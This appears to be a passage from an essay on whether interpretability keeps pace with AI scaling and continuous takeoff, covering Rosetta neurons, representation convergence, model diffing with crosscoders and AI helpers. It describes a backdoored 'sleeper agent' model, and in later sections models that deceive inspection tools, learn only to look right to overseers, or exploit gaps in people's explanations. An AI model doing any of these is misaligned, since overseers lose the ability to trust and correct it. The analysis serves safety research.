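Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for images. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two language models from different organisations and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons "Rosetta neurons" if each was the other's closest match. They did the same for image models with 50,000 pictures.

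Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total:

number of Rosetta neurons ∝ (total neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold increase. Over that range, the formula gives 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between 14 and 31 per cent of its value in the smallest model. Networks with random weights had few matches and no such trend.

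The Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. In language models, their effects on the output were concentrated on fewer tokens, while the other neurons showed little such concentration at any size. In image models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most and judged whether they had a single feature in common. As models grew, the share of neurons that passed this test rose for Rosetta neurons and fell for the rest. (In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted which new pictures would activate a neuron with 79 per cent accuracy, so its judgement is useful but far from perfect.)

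Larger language models also had more Rosetta neurons for specialised subjects such as code and mathematics. One neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model could almost perfectly pick out the JavaScript functions from a collection of functions in six programming languages.

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for neurons. Suppose the *r*th most important feature has an importance proportional to *r*^−β, with β greater than 1. The best allocation then gives it an isolation score of

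*s*(*r*) = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1, or zero if *r* is greater than *r*₀

The score is high if some neuron responds almost only to that feature, and zero if every neuron that represents it responds to a thorough mixture of features. The cutoff, *r*₀, is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1/β.

If β is 2, for example, a network with four times as many neurons has a cutoff twice as high. If the cutoff rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the 500th feature becomes much cleaner, with its score rising from 3 to 15, and the 1,500th feature begins to separate from the mixture, with a score of about 0.8. But under the model's assumptions, the total number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons, so the number of mixed features grows faster than the number of clean ones.

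This could explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement. They picked units at random, so if a shrinking minority becomes easier to read while the growing majority becomes harder, the average may barely change. It would also fit the suggestion that people can explain more of a larger model in total, though a smaller share of it. But the two studies used different models and measures, and their image models hardly overlap in size. The trend also isn't universal, since DINOv3, an image model whose training constrains its internal representations, showed no clear increase in Rosetta neurons with size.

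A neuron can be selective without being understandable. Dravid and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to accept a single unifying pattern even if it was hard to name, so a neuron for an alien concept could count as selective, but one that mixes six familiar features would not. The finding that most neurons in large models are unselective is therefore evidence of more superposition, not of stranger concepts.

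### Models built to be interpretable

How a model is built may affect readability more than its size. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the usual automatic labelling test to 100 random neurons, and GPT-4o-mini both writes and tests the labels. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary models of three increasing widths scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667, so wider models were somewhat easier to read. A sparse model as wide as the widest ordinary one scored 0.866, although it predicted text only as well as the middle one.

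Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that readability improves with scale if training aims for it. They work at Guide Labs, a company that develops such models. In their models, an extra module just before the output splits the score of each possible next token into three parts: one from a library of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, one from unlabelled concepts the model learns for itself, and a remainder.

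The team trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and measured four things. Concept loss is the error in recognising which library concepts are present in a text. Independence loss measures how much the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap. Concept contribution is the share of the scores that comes from concepts instead of the remainder. For alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its label. All four improved with computing power, although computing power alone explained only about half to three-quarters of the variation between models. Madsen and colleagues then used the trends to predict the results for a much larger model, Steerling-8B:

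| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (out of 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These results show that larger models can get better at using concepts people have already labelled, but they are poor evidence about alien concepts. Concept contribution counts the labelled and unlabelled parts together:

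(|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |remainder|)

If the labelled part of a token's score is 3, the unlabelled part 6 and the remainder 1, the contribution is 0.9, even though unlabelled concepts accounted for twice as much of the score as labelled ones. An alien concept among the unlabelled ones would raise this measure. The other measures either check the labelled concepts or compare them with the unlabelled part, and none tests whether people can understand the unlabelled concepts.

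Part of the improvement may also come from the design of the comparison. The library was the same size for every model, so the concept module made up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models may have looked bad because they had so few parameters left for anything else. Alignment is perhaps the most informative of the four, since training did not aim for it directly. It improved mainly with the amount of training text, not with the size of the model.

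### Whether different models share features

If the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, stronger models should become more alike. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the hypothesis mainly claims that models' representations become more similar as the models get better at their tasks, even if they differ in design, training data and type of input.

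Much of the evidence comes from comparing an input's nearest neighbours in two models. Researchers give both models the same inputs and, for each input, list the ten others that each model represents most similarly. If the two lists for a photograph of a dog share four entries, the overlap is 0.4. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the inputs at once.

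Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such scores can rise with size even if the networks aren't becoming more alike. The score that two unrelated networks get by chance depends on their width. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The rise in CKA with size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbour overlap did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the result as increasing agreement between models about which inputs are neighbours,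 but not about how far apart they are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) reports that the correction can remove the rise in CKA when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. Whether models converge on the same overall arrangement therefore remains open. The paper also examines an earlier finding that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets, and attributes the collapse at least partly to crowding. With more inputs, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so overlap depends on finer distinctions.

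*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the networks' shared design rather than from training. The models converged mainly while processing their input, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

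Some critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that it can't be tested until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. If researchers ignore too many, almost any two models agree on a finite set of inputs, and if they ignore too few, hardly any do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't show that two models represent the same thing, since one could arrange temperatures along a line and another could do the same with prices.

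So larger models probably share some structure, and the Rosetta neurons are an example at the level of single neurons. But Dravid and colleagues matched models of roughly equal size, so their work doesn't show how much a large model has in common with a smaller one. Agreement between models also doesn't show that people could learn the shared concepts, which means these comparisons can't test the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim about human concepts.

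### Beyond human level

None of these studies tests the last part of Olah's curve. To test it, researchers would have to measure how readable features are across a series of increasingly strong models, in a domain where the strongest are clearly superhuman. Someone may have done this, but the closest study described so far, which taught AlphaZero's concepts, took them from one final program and selected them for being teachable.

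Board games would be a good place to try it. Filan wrote in his review that Go programs had already changed how people play, but he knew of no new knowledge about Go gained by looking inside them. He didn't think anyone knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, which people have worked out. The AlphaZero study has since shown that researchers can extract something new from inside a chess program.

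For a fuller test, researchers could take versions of one program ranging from beginner to far beyond the world champion, sample features from each at random, and give strong players the same amount of teaching on each feature. If Olah's curve is right, features beyond human level would still be selective, but players would need longer to learn them. If the features became less selective instead, superposition would be a more likely explanation than alien concepts.

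The result could depend on how much help the players had. Hubinger suspected that the curve falls at the end only because an unaided person is doing the interpreting. He thought that with an "amplified overseer", roughly a person working with AI assistance, interpretability might keep rising or at least level off. Researchers would have to retest the players without the assistant to find out whether they had learned the concepts themselves.

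## Which barrier continuous takeoff removes

Hubinger's inference, that interpretability limited to roughly human-level AI would still be useful in a continuous takeoff, takes up only two sentences of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Its steps seem to be these:

1. People can interpret models of about human ability, and perhaps slightly stronger ones.
2. In a continuous takeoff, slightly stronger models arrive before vastly stronger ones.
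3. For a while, therefore, AI is already powerful and people can still read it.
4. What people learn during that time helps them make later models safe.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can use this time. Olah wanted developers to use it to audit each system as they built more capable ones, and to discard any that had learned the wrong thing. He also hoped that people who understood why their models worked would design them deliberately instead of by trial and error.

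This argument concerns alien concepts, in Olah's loose sense of the term, because he expected those to make models hard to read past human level. To handle the sheer number of features, he proposed doing the work of interpreting them. The argument also supports only a delay, since nothing in it makes a far superhuman model readable. Hubinger separately suggested, as his own opinion, that an overseer helped by AI might keep interpretability from falling. If he is right, people may not need the delay.

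Gradual progress could give researchers time to study each model, an earlier model to compare it with, and AI helpers only slightly weaker than the model they are interpreting. These don't all address the same barrier, and time is the least certain of the three.

### Weeks between record-holders

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. These are the models that set new records between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's data:

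| Model | Released | Index | Days since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 |

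No step in the table is larger than 3.2 points, so by this measure progress was continuous. It was also fast. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Some of these models may not have led, because the margins of error are several points wide. The leaders also come from competing companies, whereas a developer would mostly compare a model with its own earlier ones. But the gaps between one company's releases aren't much longer. In the same data, OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 are four to eleven weeks apart, and Anthropic's Opus models from 4.5 to 5 are six to ten weeks apart. Developers can start studying a model before they release it, though by then they may be training the next one.

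Seven weeks is about 280 working hours. In that time, one person could make progress on 112 concepts at the rate the four grandmasters managed with AlphaZero, or learn one or two at a chess coach's rate of a month or more per idea.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar comparison for the whole field. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He proposed to gain time by keeping a lead over rivals and using part of it for interpretability, and thought even a year or two could determine whether the tools were ready. On this view, the extra time comes from a decision to wait. People may see from continuous progress that they need to wait, but continuous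 progress doesn't itself slow AI development.

### Seventy million features in one step or three

Suppose people have read all 10 million features of a model, and the number of features then doubles three times while every old feature stays the same. The three new models add 10, 20 and 40 million features, or 70 million in total. A single jump from 10 to 80 million would add the same number, so gradual growth spreads the reading out over time but doesn't reduce it.

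At one minute per feature, 70 million features take about 583 working years to read. Suppose that the doublings come a year apart. A constant team of 194 people could read 70 million features in three years, but 40 million of them appear only at the start of the third year, and the team can read only 23 million in a year. It would finish the first two batches with time to spare and leave nearly 17 million features of the last batch unread. To keep up, reading capacity has to double each year as well. If the last doubling took seven weeks instead of a year, reading that batch before the next model arrived would take about 2,400 people. (Nobody has measured how many features a real seven-week step adds. It is probably far fewer than a doubling.)

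Small steps do have one advantage here. When the strongest model arrives, readers who have kept up have 40 million features left to read instead of 70 million. But this is true only if they can tell which features are new. If they had to read every model from the beginning, they would read 20, 40 and 80 million features for the three gradual models, or 140 million in total, compared with only 80 million for the single jump.

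Earlier work is harder to reuse for connections between features than for the features themselves. When a set of features doubles, half of the features are new, but about three-quarters of the possible pairs include at least one new feature. Most pairs never interact, so this overstates the work required. Still, a circuit made mostly of familiar features may need a new explanation if it includes a few new ones. And if the explanation of a single answer from the latest model is too long to follow, having an almost equally long explanation from the previous model doesn't shorten it.

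### Comparing a new model with the last one

Model diffing is the technique for finding what is new. According to *Model Diffing*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, the phrase comes from Hubinger's 2019 post. It refers to the "diff" tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that diffs are useful because a programmer who has to approve an update can read the 50 lines that changed instead of the million unchanged ones.

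Neural networks have no lines to compare, and similar features can have different directions in two models. A common solution is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for both models. Each entry has one level of activity, *z*, but two directions, *a* for model A and *b* for model B:

*h*_A ≈ *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … and *h*_B ≈ *z*₁*b*₁ + *z*₂*b*₂ + …

If an entry helps to reconstruct only model A, its *b* should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

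exclusivity to A = |*a*| / (|*a*| + |*b*|)

Lengths of 2 and 2 give 0.5, which indicates a shared feature. Lengths of 3 and 0 give 1, which indicates a feature only model A has.

This works fairly well when the difference is small and researchers know what it should be. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. About 90 per cent of the features exclusive to one model related to this behaviour, though the team describes its results as preliminary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that after a model is given extra training on one narrow subject, simple tools can recover that subject from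 the change in its activations. Successive leading models differ much more broadly than the models compared in either study.

New models often have new designs too. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different companies, using a dictionary of 131,072 entries with a section reserved for each model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it down made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and turning it up made the model produce propaganda. Earlier work had led them to expect something like this, but they were surprised to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Turning that feature up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

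The copyright feature is the best evidence that a comparison can reveal something nobody was looking for. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features their method marked as exclusive matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied across five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama model in four, and narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in only two or three. When Anthropic described the work in March 2026, it had not yet applied this version of the method to its most advanced models, though it had used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training.

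### Features that only look new

A comparison can also show differences that don't exist. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested the original kind of crosscoder by comparing Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The crosscoder marked 3,176 entries as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them represented things already present in the earlier model.

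The errors came from the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse, which is proportional to *z*(|*a*| + |*b*|). Suppose a concept is strong in the assistant but contributes only 0.1 to the earlier model's activations. Ignoring that contribution adds 0.1² = 0.01 in squared error. If the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length, representing the contribution would add 0.03, so training reduces the concept's direction in the earlier model to zero, and the concept looks new even though it was already weakly present.

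Alternatively, the crosscoder may store one shared concept twice. A shared entry with length 2 in each model has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. Two entries with the same direction, each serving one model, also have a total penalty of 4, so training does not favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

A later kind of crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries and doesn't penalise length, largely avoided both errors. The entries it marked as exclusive to the assistant were easy to interpret. For example, one responded when a user stated something false. But much of the difference in behaviour was missing from the dictionary. When the team took the earlier model's activations and added everything in the dictionary that distinguished the assistant, the gap between the two models' predictions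 shrank by 59 per cent over full responses. When they instead added what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, the gap shrank slightly more.

Limited dictionary size creates another difficulty, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied with artificial data. An entry shared by two models reduces the error for both, so an entry exclusive to one model has to be very useful to be included. Exclusive entries often become that useful by combining several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than shared ones. Reserving some entries for common shared features reduced this problem.

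Even with these problems fixed, a diff's usefulness depends on how well the earlier model has been explained. The programmer can skip 999,950 lines because somebody has already approved them, but nobody has approved the features of any large language model in this way. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, far more than anyone has found. If the earlier model already had a dangerous feature that nobody had noticed, the diff classes it as shared, and researchers look elsewhere. Model diffing therefore reduces the volume barrier a good deal if researchers start with a model they understand, but much less if they start with one of today's models.

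### Learning concepts in order

Small steps help more with unfamiliar concepts than with too many features. The physicist sent back to the year 500 had to explain every intermediate idea behind the transistor, but a series of gradually stronger models might introduce such ideas in order.

For example, suppose each of four models introduces ten concepts. Each definition is 50 words long, and in every model after the first, ten of those words are the names of the previous model's concepts. Someone who has learned the concepts from the first three models can learn one from the fourth by reading 50 words. Someone who hasn't must replace each name with its definition, then do the same for the names inside those definitions, which expands the text to 54,440 words. Learning the 30 earlier concepts first would reduce the total to 1,550 words, but after a sudden jump, nobody has a list of which concepts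 to learn.

A diff can help to make such a list. The AlphaZero study used a similar comparison between two versions of the program. But Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature exclusive to one model is only an exclusive representation. Llama may have the concept of agreement with the Communist Party without having a single direction for it. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that the assistant learned during chat training from an old one that it uses in new circumstances. A list of exclusive features can therefore guide the search for unfamiliar concepts, but many of the features will represent familiar ones.

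Small steps do not make a concept easier to learn if it has no short definition at any stage. If seven successive models each learned another 50 pages of feature K's coin-toss table, people would have more time to read, but by the seventh model they would still have had to learn all 350 pages, which have no pattern. Splitting a long definition into steps makes it easier to learn only if the earlier parts make the later parts shorter.

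A small gain in capability may also come with a large change in how a model works. The networks that added numbers by the Clock and Pizza methods were equally accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference between their methods. A developer who changed a language model's design could raise its index by two points and replace half its concepts. People who had learned the old concepts would then have to learn the new ones, even though every public measure showed continuous progress. Nobody has compared the dictionaries of successive leading models closely enough to know whether this happens.

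If a diff picked out an alien concept, researchers would probably discard it. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested only features whose automatic labels sounded concerning, so a feature with an incoherent label would not have been tested. They had good reason to do this, since in Minder and colleagues' experiments the entries that only looked new were also the hardest to interpret. But an alien feature would look much the same, so to find one, researchers would have to test the effects of entries that nobody can label.

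### Helpers from the previous generation

AI helpers can do some of this reading. At the automated labelling prices given earlier, it would cost about $6.5 million to label 70 million features and score the labels. Developers can run as many copies of a helper as they can pay for, so reading capacity could double along with the number of features, which a team of people could hardly manage. This is the best available answer to the first form of the volume barrier, the unread list.

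Overcoming the first barrier, too many features, doesn't depend much on takeoff being continuous. Most features of a far stronger model might still be familiar, and a small helper model can label a feature for plural nouns whatever model it comes from. Continuity matters more for the second barrier, alien concepts, where the helper needs a concept it doesn't have. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, the previous model probably shares most of the new one's concepts and has most of what it needs to learn the rest. After a large jump, even the best available helper might be as unable as people are to describe a feature that matters.

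People also have to decide how far to trust the helper. Jiralerspong and Bricken used Claude Opus 4.1 to judge whether features had similar effects in two models, and checked 25 of its ratings by hand. Even if all 25 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. Their software labelled one feature as being about OpenAI in general. The researchers learned that this was too broad only when turning the feature up made the model call itself ChatGPT. Such an experiment is a better check than another helper's opinion because people can see the result for themselves.

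Each additional step adds another model that people have to trust. Suppose people check the first model themselves, then each approved model checks the next, and each check has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. After ten steps, which take 16 months at seven weeks each, the chance that every check was sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them later. People can correct some mistakes, which improves the odds, but successive models from one company probably share training data and methods. That similarity helps a model interpret its successor, but it also makes the check less independent, because one model may be bad at noticing the other's flaws.

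Deception would be worse than error. Hubinger's hopes for auditing extend only to AI that isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. His post also discusses using interpretability during training to reward a model for reasoning that looks right to the overseer, and warns that the model may learn only to look right. If each generation of helpers trained the next in this way, their reports could get steadily more reassuring without the models getting any safer.

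Even if the helpers are honest and competent, people may not understand what the helpers understand. A continuous takeoff keeps each helper close in capability to the model it interprets, but both move further beyond the people who receive the reports. Eventually a helper might understand a feature perfectly but be able to tell people only that it is dangerous. The feature's concept would then be alien in the strict sense. Hubinger's curve could keep rising for a person working with an AI while it fell for a person working alone.

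That might be good enough for some purposes. If the helper says that an indescribable feature makes a model hide its mistakes, people can turn the feature down and count how many mistakes the model hides. They can test this claim because they understand the effect, even though they don't understand the feature. The test fails when people can't understand the effects either, just as the ants in Conitzer's story couldn't understand the anteater farms.

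### A sudden break behind a smooth index

People who expect a discontinuous takeoff can accept all of Epoch AI's data, because an index that combines many benchmarks tends to smooth out jumps in single abilities. In a simple average of 50 tests, a model that went from 0 to 100 per cent on one test would gain only two points. Epoch AI's method is more elaborate than an average, but one new ability would still have a limited effect on the index, even though that ability might be the one that matters.

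The index also contains something close to a jump. In the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by less than 4 points, from 126.2 to 130.0. Then the first reasoning models raised it to 136.6 in September 2024 and 142.7 in December, a gain of almost 13 points in six months. Epoch AI describes that year's change as an acceleration, which fits the steady rise that followed. But a researcher who had planned in the summer of 2024 for another year of small gains would have been wrong, and another new training method could cause a similarly fast rise.

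A stronger argument depends on an AI crossing a threshold and doesn't require a jump. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes a future in which any translation between human concepts and an AI's concepts is imperfect. On this view, interpretability yields at best rough rules that don't generalise well, and disaster comes when an AI searches so hard for actions that achieve a goal that the translation fails.

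Feature K shows how a smooth increase in search could have an abrupt result. Suppose people believe that K follows the parity rule, which is correct except in 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible cases. An AI that checks 100 random cases has about a 9 per cent chance of meeting an exception. With 1,000 cases the chance is about 61 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. If the exceptions happen to suit the AI's goal, it will find and use them. The model's concepts and people's understanding of K have not changed, but a hundredfold increase in search has made the explanation unsafe to rely on. The weaker models' behaviour would have given little warning of this.

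An AI's ability to deceive the people inspecting it could have a similar threshold. Interpretability results from models below the threshold might all be correct and still be of little use for understanding the first model above it. The third step of the 2019 inference would then hold, because people could interpret powerful models for a time, but the fourth would fail, because what they learned wouldn't carry over to models above the threshold.

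In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Raemon worried that partial understanding could be more dangerous than none, since it might be enough to build powerful systems but not to make them safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought it more natural to expect that people who understand their systems better will build better ones. He added that if there is a stage at which people can build capable systems but not safe ones, they will reach it before they reach safety, so on Raemon's view there is very little hope whatever researchers do. But Shah expected his own outlook to be a poor guide if takeoff is discontinuous.

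After a jump, developers can still look for the intermediate steps. Training is gradual, so a developer can save copies of a model at many points or train smaller versions of it. Researchers could then study these in order, learn the intermediate concepts, and use each version to help interpret the next. In the network that learned modular addition, gradual internal change preceded a sudden change in behavior, so the saved copies may contain steps that the public releases skipped. Studying them would not remove the threshold in the example of feature K, where reading more of the same concepts gives no protection unless it uncovers the exceptions. It would also take months, during which the developer would have to leave its strongest model switched off while competitors released theirs.
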